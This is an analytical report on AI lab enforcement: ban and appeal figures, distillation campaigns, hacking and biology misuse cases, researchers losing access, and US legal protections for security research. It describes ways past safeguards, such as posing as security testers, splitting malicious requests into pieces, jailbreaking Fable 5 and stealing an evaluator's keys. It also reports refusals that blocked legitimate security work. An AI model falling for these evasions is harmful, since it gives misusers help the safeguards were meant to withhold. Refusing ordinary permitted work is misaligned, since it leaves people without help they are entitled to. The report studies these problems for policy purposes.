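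A company can also make testing harder unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which blocked the cheapest form of log probability tracking there.

Much larger changes to closed models have gone unnoticed. Chauvin and colleagues note in their paper on B3IT that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At their worst, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, more than 500 times the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden limits.

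### What version identifiers and fallback logs would solve

Labs could make some of this testing unnecessary by attaching a signed version identifier to every answer. A cryptographic signature lets anyone confirm that the lab issued the identifier and that nobody has altered it since. If the signature also covered the request, the settings and the answer, a reseller could no longer pass off a cheap model as an expensive one or secretly lower the reasoning effort.

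Signed identifiers would also help with honest replications. An identifier covering both the weights and the safeguards would have shown evaluators that Fable 5's safeguards changed between Mercor's tests in June and July. An identifier for the weights alone would not have revealed that kind of change, nor would it have revealed prompt modification or steering vectors, which leave the weights unchanged.

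A signature proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true, so a lab could put the same signed identifier on normal and weakened answers. The signed record wouldn't help a researcher notice this deception. If a leak or an official investigation later exposed it, the record would help prove it, and that risk might deter a lab.

Cai and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights they are running. In their test with a small Llama model, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3% under heavy load. Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but they would no longer have to trust the lab's account of what it was running. But the certificate shows only that the software matches a known fingerprint. It would still be valid if the software contained a hidden limit, so someone outside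 the lab would have to inspect the code.

An evaluator can publish logged fallback notices alongside her scores so that readers can recalculate the results under a different rule for flagged tasks. But the notices cover only the interventions that Anthropic chooses to report. Under the original policy, a log would have correctly listed Fable 5 as the model behind every weakened answer, but it would not have shown that the answers had been weakened.

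## What enforcement records and misuse reports show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the most notable misuse it dealt with between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion and the large-scale copying of its models. These cases are a good reason to let a lab close accounts quickly. The ban totals are much less informative, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason or by type of user.

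### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic published its enforcement figures for late 2025 on its Transparency Hub in January and added those for the next six months in July (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals as a share of bans | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6% | 1,700 | 3.3% |
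| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5% | 42,000 | 10.6% |

About the same share of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but appeals were three times as likely to succeed in the second. Anthropic doesn't give a reason. It may have wrongly banned more people, perhaps because it needed cruder detection to deal with so many accounts. Its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or better at spotting mistakes.

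The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all bans. Someone who thinks Anthropic has banned her unfairly is more likely to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts. If the 42,000 successful appeals were the only mistakes, Anthropic would have got 0.4% of its bans wrong. That is probably too low, because some innocent people will have given up or switched to another company's model instead of appealing. If everyone who didn't appeal had an equally good case, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts, which is almost certainly far too high.

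Neither figure contains information about researchers. A ban counts the same whether the user was planning a cyberattack or using the service harmlessly from an unsupported country. If Anthropic had mistakenly banned 1,000 researchers, they would be less than 0.01% of the total. The total also leaves out warnings and classifier blocks, which can disrupt a study without ending it. Anthropic breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by detection method, so it could presumably do something similar for bans.

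The misuse cases don't explain the total either. Even if Anthropic banned all of the roughly 24,000 accounts used in the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February, they would make up only 0.2% of the 11.4 million.

OpenAI and Google have also disclosed misuse. Just Security, a website about law and national security, reports that OpenAI told the US House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google published a threat tracker on distillation in 2026, according to Anthropic. Neither is a count of bans and appeals, so neither helps show whether Anthropic's overturn rate is unusual.

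### Distillation campaigns

By September, Anthropic had attributed further distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The February disclosure had covered 16 million exchanges in all. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic had built new tools for finding these campaigns.

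If Anthropic's account is accurate, the evidence of intent is strong. Alibaba saved Claude's written-out reasoning and converted it into training data for its Qwen models, which a researcher measuring Claude's accuracy would have no reason to do. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It did this almost 300,000 times in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

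Anthropic also gave reasons for blaming particular companies for the campaigns it disclosed in February. It said it had matched technical data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign to that company's public product plans. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic hasn't published the request data. Anthropic also competes with the labs it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three accused companies had responded. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek offers some support for Anthropic's account, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest.

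Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. In its own experiments, a model distilled from a leading one could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. The leading model's safeguards didn't carry over. If other researchers confirm this, labs will have a safety reason to protect even ordinary coding answers. But confirming it would require a distillation experiment, and Anthropic's terms forbid outsiders from running one on Claude without permission.

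### Intrusions and people posing as security testers

Intent is clearer in the hacking cases because they had victims. A French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took records of party members and donors. Extortionists whom Anthropic links to the criminal group ShinyHunters copied more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, then posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom.

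Outside sources also support some of the evidence. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used compromised hotel wifi to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft published a report on the same method in July. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an outside research project. Independent investigators can therefore help a lab enforce its rules, although their own work can also break them.

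Attackers sometimes present themselves as security researchers. In an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators told Claude it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was testing defences. One of the extortionists in the 2026 cases claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted.

Attackers and honest researchers can even do the same technical work. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, which included two undergraduates, used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and tested its attacks on copies in its own lab, as honest vulnerability researchers do. But the group also tried to break into the same kinds of product on government networks. An AI company that saw only the search for flaws would have had little basis for telling the group from a university security course,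 and a user's assurance that she is testing defences doesn't settle the matter.

Attackers also target the people who test AI. A Russian-speaking group tricked an AI company's automated evaluation system into handing over its API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid account. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It wanted a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but never got one. Labs therefore have a legitimate reason to be careful about which evaluators get early access or looser limits, since anyone who steals an evaluator's key gets the same privileges.

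Stolen keys also put ordinary researchers at risk. Criminals constantly search public code for exposed keys, and anything they do with one appears to come from its owner. Researchers often publish their code so that others can repeat their work, and a student who accidentally leaves her key in the files could lose her account because of somebody else's attack.

### The five biology cases

Anthropic's biology cases are the hardest to judge. All five involve dual-use research, which could help people prevent harm or cause it. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

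| Research | What concerned Anthropic | Possible benefit or innocent purpose | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | A military institute was to do the work, and the platform carrying the requests evaded regional blocks | Better vaccines and treatments | None at first, because a classifier blocked the requests; later, help with editing |
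| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The researcher hid his or her location, and the plan included airborne spread | Earlier recognition of dangerous natural strains | Mainly clerical help, from two weak models |
| Finding how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | The request came through a covert reseller, and the lab planned to use live viruses | The plan focused on weakening the virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
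| Building an atlas of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Some of the toxins cause paralysis, and a state supported the work | The stated aim was painkillers and other medicines | Help with building the atlas and the software |
| Redesigning toxins | The researcher told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports | Most of the stated targets were medical | Help with the research and the reports |

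There is good evidence that these researchers evaded Anthropic's controls, but only weak evidence that any of them wanted a weapon. Anthropic suspected each of them of having links to a government or military in a banned country, hiding their location and identity, or both, according to an NBC News summary quoted by Common Dreams. But scientists in an unsupported country have to hide their location to use Claude, even if they are studying crop diseases, so concealment isn't much evidence of a harmful purpose.

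The chikungunya case is the most worrying because the project aimed to make the virus more harmful and the proposed site was military. The instruction to describe the toxins vaguely is also suspicious, though scientists sometimes conceal details to protect unpublished work. The evidence of harmful intent is weakest in the orthopoxvirus and venom cases, where the researchers described a medical or protective purpose and Anthropic found nothing that contradicted it.

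Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, took a more severe view, calling them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. State sponsorship alone doesn't indicate a weapons programme, because governments fund much ordinary virology. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

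A scientist's honest description of her work wouldn't settle the question either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

In both toxin cases, Anthropic's formal reason for banning the users was that they had evaded its regional restrictions. It could establish this without deciding what the research was for. A biologist who uses her own name in a supported country wouldn't be banned on that ground, though the classifiers might still block her questions.

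### Why labs look for volume and repetition

Misuse can be hard to recognise in a single request. The operator of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while pretending that its invented characters were real people. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

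Distillation is similar. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of businesses might send something like that, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, because few customers need so many answers to such similar questions. Automated searches for ways past a model's safeguards also depend on large numbers of queries.

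A limit on each account's volume wouldn't catch the biggest campaigns. At its campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 requests per account per day. Moonshot relayed its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, averaging fewer than six per account per day. By contrast, a university group repeating a coding test could send 150,000 requests from a single account.

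A strict daily cap would therefore stop the university group but not Moonshot. To catch Moonshot, a lab has to link thousands of low-volume accounts to the same customer through signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods.

### How an accurate detector can still flag researchers

Suppose a lab has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 misuse the service and 100 belong to researchers whose traffic looks like misuse. Its detector flags 95% of each group and only 0.1% of all other accounts. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search for rare behaviour.

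The detector flags 950 misusers and 95 researchers. It also flags 0.1% of the 998,900 ordinary users, or about 1,000 people. Only 46% of the flagged accounts belong to misusers, so if the lab automatically banned every flagged account, more than half of its bans would be mistakes.

The lab could fix most of those mistakes by cutting false alarms among ordinary users by 90%. Misusers would then make up 83% of the flagged accounts, which the lab could truthfully report as a large improvement, but the detector would still flag 95 of the 100 researchers.

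Researchers benefit only if the lab uses evidence that distinguishes them from misusers. Suppose the lab bans a flagged account only when it matches other suspicious accounts in payment details or timing. If 90% of flagged misusers and 5% of other flagged users match, the lab bans about five researchers instead of 95.

| Rule for banning | Misusers banned | Researchers banned | Ordinary users banned | Misusers as a share of bans |
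|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every flagged account | 950 | 95 | 999 | 46% |
| The same, with a tenth of the false alarms among ordinary users | 950 | 95 | 100 | 83% |
| Original detector, plus evidence of coordination | 855 | 5 | 50 | 94% |

The extra requirement lets another 95 misusers escape. Some of them would work alone, like the consultant who apparently used a single Claude subscription to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. A lab might accept those misses when it is looking for spam, but not when it is looking for someone making a biological weapon. It could also ask flagged users to explain themselves or verify their identity before it bans them, which would take more staff time but let fewer misusers escape.

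If 10,000 accounts misused the service instead of 1,000, they would make up about 90% of the accounts flagged by the original detector. People who run fake accounts open them by the thousand, so the true share of misusers may be much higher than in the example. That would make the lab's bans more accurate overall, but a researcher would still have a 95% chance of being flagged.

### Whether bans push misuse elsewhere

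Bans accomplish less when people return with a new account or switch to another model, as happened in several of Anthropic's own cases. The company banned the operator of the chikungunya platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities and had changed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. When Anthropic closed one of Alibaba's two pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other.

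Stronger safeguards can have the same effect. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company, which it judged to have weaker protections. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Fable's strict classifiers, which caused outside evaluators so much trouble, may be part of the reason. But attackers may also have avoided Fable because Opus was cheaper and less restricted.

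Restricting people to a weaker model can still reduce the harm they do. Anthropic's classifiers confined the bird flu researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which the company considers incapable of expert biology. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them, but Anthropic estimates that they gave much less help than a stronger model would have. This benefit disappears if another company offers a model as strong as the ones Anthropic withheld but with weaker safeguards, so it matters that Anthropic shares information about misuse with other labs.

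British government evidence suggests that attackers now have plenty of alternatives. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns organisations about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

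The increase seems to have been recent. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

This is consistent with displacement, but to establish it, the agency would need to know that the attackers had previously used a well-guarded model and left because of a ban or a block. Many may never have had an account with a leading lab. The attackers also had other reasons to choose cheaper models. In August, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) described researchers' growing concern about what those models could do. The attacks might have increased just as much if no lab had banned anyone.

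The agency also found attackers using software designed for red teaming, including PentAGI, which appears in Anthropic's cases too. Defenders use the same software on systems they have permission to test, so a lab can't treat its presence as proof of an attack.

Open models and resold access call for different responses. No lab can ban someone from a model already on their own computer. But a reseller's requests still reach the lab's servers, so closing the reseller's accounts cuts off its customers, at least for a while. The British findings strengthen the case for pursuing resellers, but weaken the case for blocking a researcher's routine security question when an attacker could get the same answer from a free model. Blocking makes more sense for the most dangerous abilities of the strongest closed models, as long as open models lack those abilities.

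## What researchers report about bans, warnings and deterrence

Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the accounts it bans belong to researchers, so most of the evidence about these bans comes from people who lost access. A few have described their cases under their own names, while others appear only as anonymous examples. People who decided not to run a test have rarely left a record of that decision.

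### Researchers who tested the AI itself

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, four companies had suspended accounts during public interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Midjourney had done so most often. The paper omits details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous.

The claim that Anthropic suspended researchers' accounts is credible because the paper's 23 co-authors included active red teamers, who were likely to hear about such cases. But it doesn't show how common suspensions were, what most of the suspended researchers had asked the models to do, or whether they got their accounts back. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, although many researchers hesitated to red team its models.

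The paper describes one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who found that Midjourney could produce near-copies of copyrighted images. Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300. The first ban came within eight hours of his investigation and posting of the results. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney gave him no warning or justification, and made it hard to open a new account by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

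The timing suggests that Midjourney reacted to Southen's work, but it doesn't show whether the company objected to his publishing the results or to his prompts, which it could have seen as attempts to infringe copyright. Midjourney later changed its terms to threaten legal costs for users who knowingly infringed copyright. Longpre and colleagues saw this as a way of deterring research like Southen's.

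Tim Boucher, who researches online trust and safety, stopped testing after an AI company suspended his account. He writes in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming* that he found a major image generator would reliably produce nude images of people without their consent, against the company's rules. The company had no private channel for reporting the flaw, so he published it. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it, and the company immediately suspended Boucher's account without explanation or a chance to appeal.

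A second journalist then found the flaw was still there. Boucher didn't check again, because he believed opening another account could make him liable under US copyright law. He also became "extremely reluctant" to do similar work on any other platform.

Boucher's account is unusually useful because he identifies a specific test he would otherwise have run. The two journalists support his claim about the flaw but not his explanation for the suspension. He doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't ask for its side. He was also making a case to the US Copyright Office, which was considering an exemption for AI research. He says the law worried him at least as much as the ban did, and that he wouldn't have published the flaw if he had known about the legal risk. A company's promise not to suspend him would therefore have removed only part of the deterrent.

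### People who used AI as a tool

The better-documented cases from 2026 involve people who were studying something other than the model. A security researcher known online as log4j used OpenAI's Codex to reverse engineer his own Samsung television, that is, to work out how its software operates without the original code. OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse" on 23 October, two days after he shared the work publicly, and he lost about $500 in credit.

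The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The evidence for the apology is an email screenshot that log4j posted. The apology fits earlier public comments by Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, quotes him as saying that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex.

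It is therefore fairly clear that OpenAI made a mistake. It is less certain what log4j did with Codex. He says he never used it to look for vulnerabilities to attack or to write exploits, but only he and OpenAI can see his requests. His case is evidence about how accurately OpenAI detects misuse, but he was testing a television, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI punishes people for exposing flaws in its models.

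Koebler reports that some other Codex users received warnings or restrictions after asking it to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans to 12 October and notes that all of them concerned OpenAI. Claude Code users reported refusals, which stop a task but leave the account open. Some in both groups said they were moving to models that run on their own computers.

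Refusals have disrupted professional security work too. Schneier writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse an attack on its own systems. According to 新智元, Claude's safeguards had treated the analysis as an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions by the attacker.

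People can lose access even after a lab has approved them. OpenAI began a programme for defensive security work in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In August, five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost this access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI blamed a technical error. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user on OpenAI's forum wrote that the company had confirmed the fault and asked them to verify again, but the new check found them ineligible. Another user reported losing access on 19 August. Either user may be one of the five who spoke to TechCrunch.

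A technical fault interrupts a study as much as a ban does, but it probably deters researchers less. A researcher who knows her access failed by accident has no reason to avoid a sensitive topic next time. If she can't find out why she lost access, she may avoid the topic anyway.

The weakest case is another post on OpenAI's forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*. Its writer claims that OpenAI admitted the ban was a mistake but didn't restore access to more than two years of conversations. Nobody else has confirmed this, and the post doesn't describe any safety research.

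| Who lost access | What they were doing | Company's explanation | Outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous researchers at four companies, by March 2024 | Public interest research on AI | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | Moderate that it happened, weak on the details |
| Southen, Midjourney | Testing for copied images | None, according to his co-authors | Three bans | Good for the bans, moderate for the reason |
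| Boucher, unnamed image company | Testing for nude images | None, according to him | Stopped testing | Moderate, because it is detailed but one-sided |
| log4j, OpenAI | Reverse engineering his television | "Cyber abuse", then a mistake | Restored after 11 days | Fairly good for the mistake, weak for his exact requests |
| Other Codex users (some only warned) | Reverse engineering | "Mostly accidental" | Mostly unknown | Weak for any one case |
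| Five researchers in OpenAI's trusted access programme | Cybersecurity work | Technical error | Unclear | Fairly good, because OpenAI acknowledged a fault |
| Forum user, OpenAI | Unclear | An error, according to the user | Still locked out when posting | Weak |

### Why the public cases are a poor sample

OpenAI's apology to log4j followed a public argument involving Eric S. Raymond, a well-known figure in open-source software. A student with few followers might have waited longer for a reply or never received one. Cases that become public may therefore make labs look better at correcting their mistakes than they are. They may also exaggerate how often researchers are the ones banned, because a ban on a researcher is more newsworthy than a ban on a spammer.

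Banned users can leave out requests that would make them look bad, and some won't know which request led to the ban. Labs rarely reply in detail. They have some good reasons, since a full answer could reveal a customer's private conversations or teach an attacker how to avoid detection. The biology cases that Anthropic published in September are also one-sided, because they include Anthropic's reasons for the bans but not the scientists' accounts.

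Complaints about bans don't cover tests that researchers never ran, and such tests rarely leave a written record. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a study of how the instructions given to red teamers affect the harmful behaviour they find. They report in their ethics statement that they asked several companies for permission to test closed models, received no response and left those models out.

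The researchers ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models in place of closed ones, and repeated the experiment on one proprietary model they were authorized to test. The main patterns held on that model too, but the attacks succeeded less often. The success rates on open models therefore don't show how well the closed models left out of the study would have resisted.

No company threatened Feffer and colleagues, as far as their statement shows. They had decided to follow the rules, so the lack of replies stopped that part of the study. Four of the nine authors worked at Google, so an unknown student asking for the same permission could hardly expect to do better. This is only one case, but it shows that a researcher can ask for the authorization the labs' terms require and get no reply.

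Their literature review also shows that contract terms haven't stopped red teaming in general. It covers 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. But some came from the labs themselves or used open-weight models, so the total doesn't show how much independent work on closed models went ahead without permission.

### What surveys and the open letter can show

No good survey measures how often the fear of a ban stops researchers from testing a model. The nearest interview study is *Organization Matters* (2025), which covers 17 people involved in red teaming in China. The researchers found participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so the study has no meaningful response rate. Five participants were university researchers and two worked for independent red-teaming companies. The questions concerned participants' daily work, strategies and methods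 of assessing risk, not suspensions or tests they had avoided.

Longpre and colleagues offer more direct testimony, but it comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They don't report the number of participants or a set list of questions. They say many researchers copy a kind of test only after someone else has tried it. Some choose milder problems, such as harmful text instead of harmful images, or share their findings only with close contacts. They also say researchers favour Meta's Llama models, which can be tested on their own machines without risking an account.

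These effects are plausible, though the last one has other explanations. Open-weight models also let researchers keep a fixed version and examine its internal workings, so some would prefer them even if no lab banned anyone.

The paper acknowledges that its sample is skewed because it leaves out people who chose not to do safety research, which would tend to understate deterrence. But people who had been suspended were probably more likely to discuss the subject, and the authors were arguing for stronger protections, both of which would tend to overstate it. The discussions don't show which effect was larger.

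About 350 researchers signed an open letter that accompanied the proposal in 2024, asking for fairer access and basic protections for good-faith research, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (Longpre, 2024). This shows that the concern extended well beyond the people who wrote the paper. But signing the letter doesn't mean that a researcher had lost an account or abandoned a test, and nobody knows how many researchers read it and disagreed.

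The number of signatures could also understate how common the fear is. Longpre said many researchers without connections to the leading labs worried about losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at those companies, which would give them a reason not to sign. The letter is also more than two years old, so it can't show what researchers think of the labs' current rules.

A survey could do better, but only if enough people answered. If 200 of 1,000 researchers replied and 60 of them said they had dropped a test for fear of a ban, that would be 30% of the replies. The true share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, because anywhere from none to all of the 800 who didn't reply might have dropped a test for the same reason. The survey would also have to ask about cost and refusals, which can stop a study even when the researcher doesn't fear a ban.

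Fear may also affect what outsiders learn from people inside the labs. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They denied wrongdoing and said the company's communications had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI said they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns. The three were employees with confidentiality duties, so their case is weak evidence of how risky it is to test a public model. But it may make OpenAI's staff more cautious about helping an outside group understand a puzzling result.

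### The June 2026 access order

In June 2026, researchers lost access to Fable 5 because of a government order, not because they had broken a lab's rules. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

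Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a 19-day suspension.

Officials had grown more worried since Anthropic warned earlier in the year that a Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's technology council, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* lists Chinese access to Mythos and a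 phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as other reported causes of alarm.

The government's general worry was reasonable, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and a method that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos. But Amazon's method seems to have done much less than that. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

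Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outside experts who saw Amazon's findings agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has some interest in the matter too. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions.

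Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, made the most specific objection in a post quoted by Willison (2026). She argued that Amazon's researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, like those people make when they repair software and test the repair, and that a lab couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Her argument has some support, because Anthropic later acknowledged that the classifier it added to block the method also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

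The episode could make researchers more reluctant to report a weakness. Someone who finds a minor flaw can't control how a government will react, and this time everyone who was testing the model lost access to it as a result. Axios also reports that Anthropic brought in a security researcher to assess Amazon's concerns, and that the administration then called that researcher a "radical Democrat". It is unknown whether anyone has withheld a finding since.

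Anthropic responded by opening a programme for security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have scored low on that criterion, and an agreed score might have given officials a reason to wait.

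Other models also became harder to access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the administration had approved, although it said this kind of approval process shouldn't become the long-term default. Schneier argues that American companies now restrict their best models partly because they fear a government ban. An independent researcher who wants to test such a model on the day it is released may therefore need approval from both a company and a government.

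The order was worse for researchers abroad than an ordinary suspension because they could do nothing to comply with it. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so a German doctoral student at an American university was in the same position as her colleagues in Berlin. Americans lost Fable 5 too, but only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. Mythos 5 returned first to US organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. If labs learn to verify nationality, a similar order could cut off only the foreign members of American research teams.

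## How security and platform research gained legal protection

Boucher stopped testing partly because he thought opening another account could break US copyright law. Security researchers have worried about the same law since the late 1990s, and researchers who study social media have faced legal threats and account bans. Both groups have since gained some protection, mainly against prosecution and lawsuits. AI researchers can rely on parts of it, but very little of it stops a company from closing an account.

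### The two US statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A company can also sue under the Act if a violation costs it at least $5,000 in a year. Congress had hackers in mind, but prosecutors and companies later argued that people who broke a website's terms of service had exceeded their authorised access. On that reading, a researcher who used a script to access an AI app in breach of the lab's terms could be committing a crime.

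Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids people to circumvent technology, such as passwords or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers software, so the ban can apply to people looking for security flaws. In 2001, a team led by Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music copy protection after the recording industry warned them about the DMCA. They presented it a few months later, after going to court.

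The DMCA has permanent exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*). Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers won one in 2015 and a broader one in 2018. The broader exemption covers good-faith research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed to the testing.

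The exemption protects only people who bypass access controls themselves. The Librarian of Congress can't exempt anyone who supplies others with tools for doing so, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

### How courts narrowed the CFAA

The case closest to AI testing is *Sandvig v. Barr*. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create accounts for fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. In 2016, with the American Civil Liberties Union's help, they and other researchers challenged the CFAA, arguing that it violated their right to free speech.

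In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, John Bates, ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that otherwise every website owner could write criminal law. Because the planned research was legal under the Act, he dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question. The ruling helps anyone who wants to test an AI app with fictitious users or a script, because anyone can sign up for the app. But it came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

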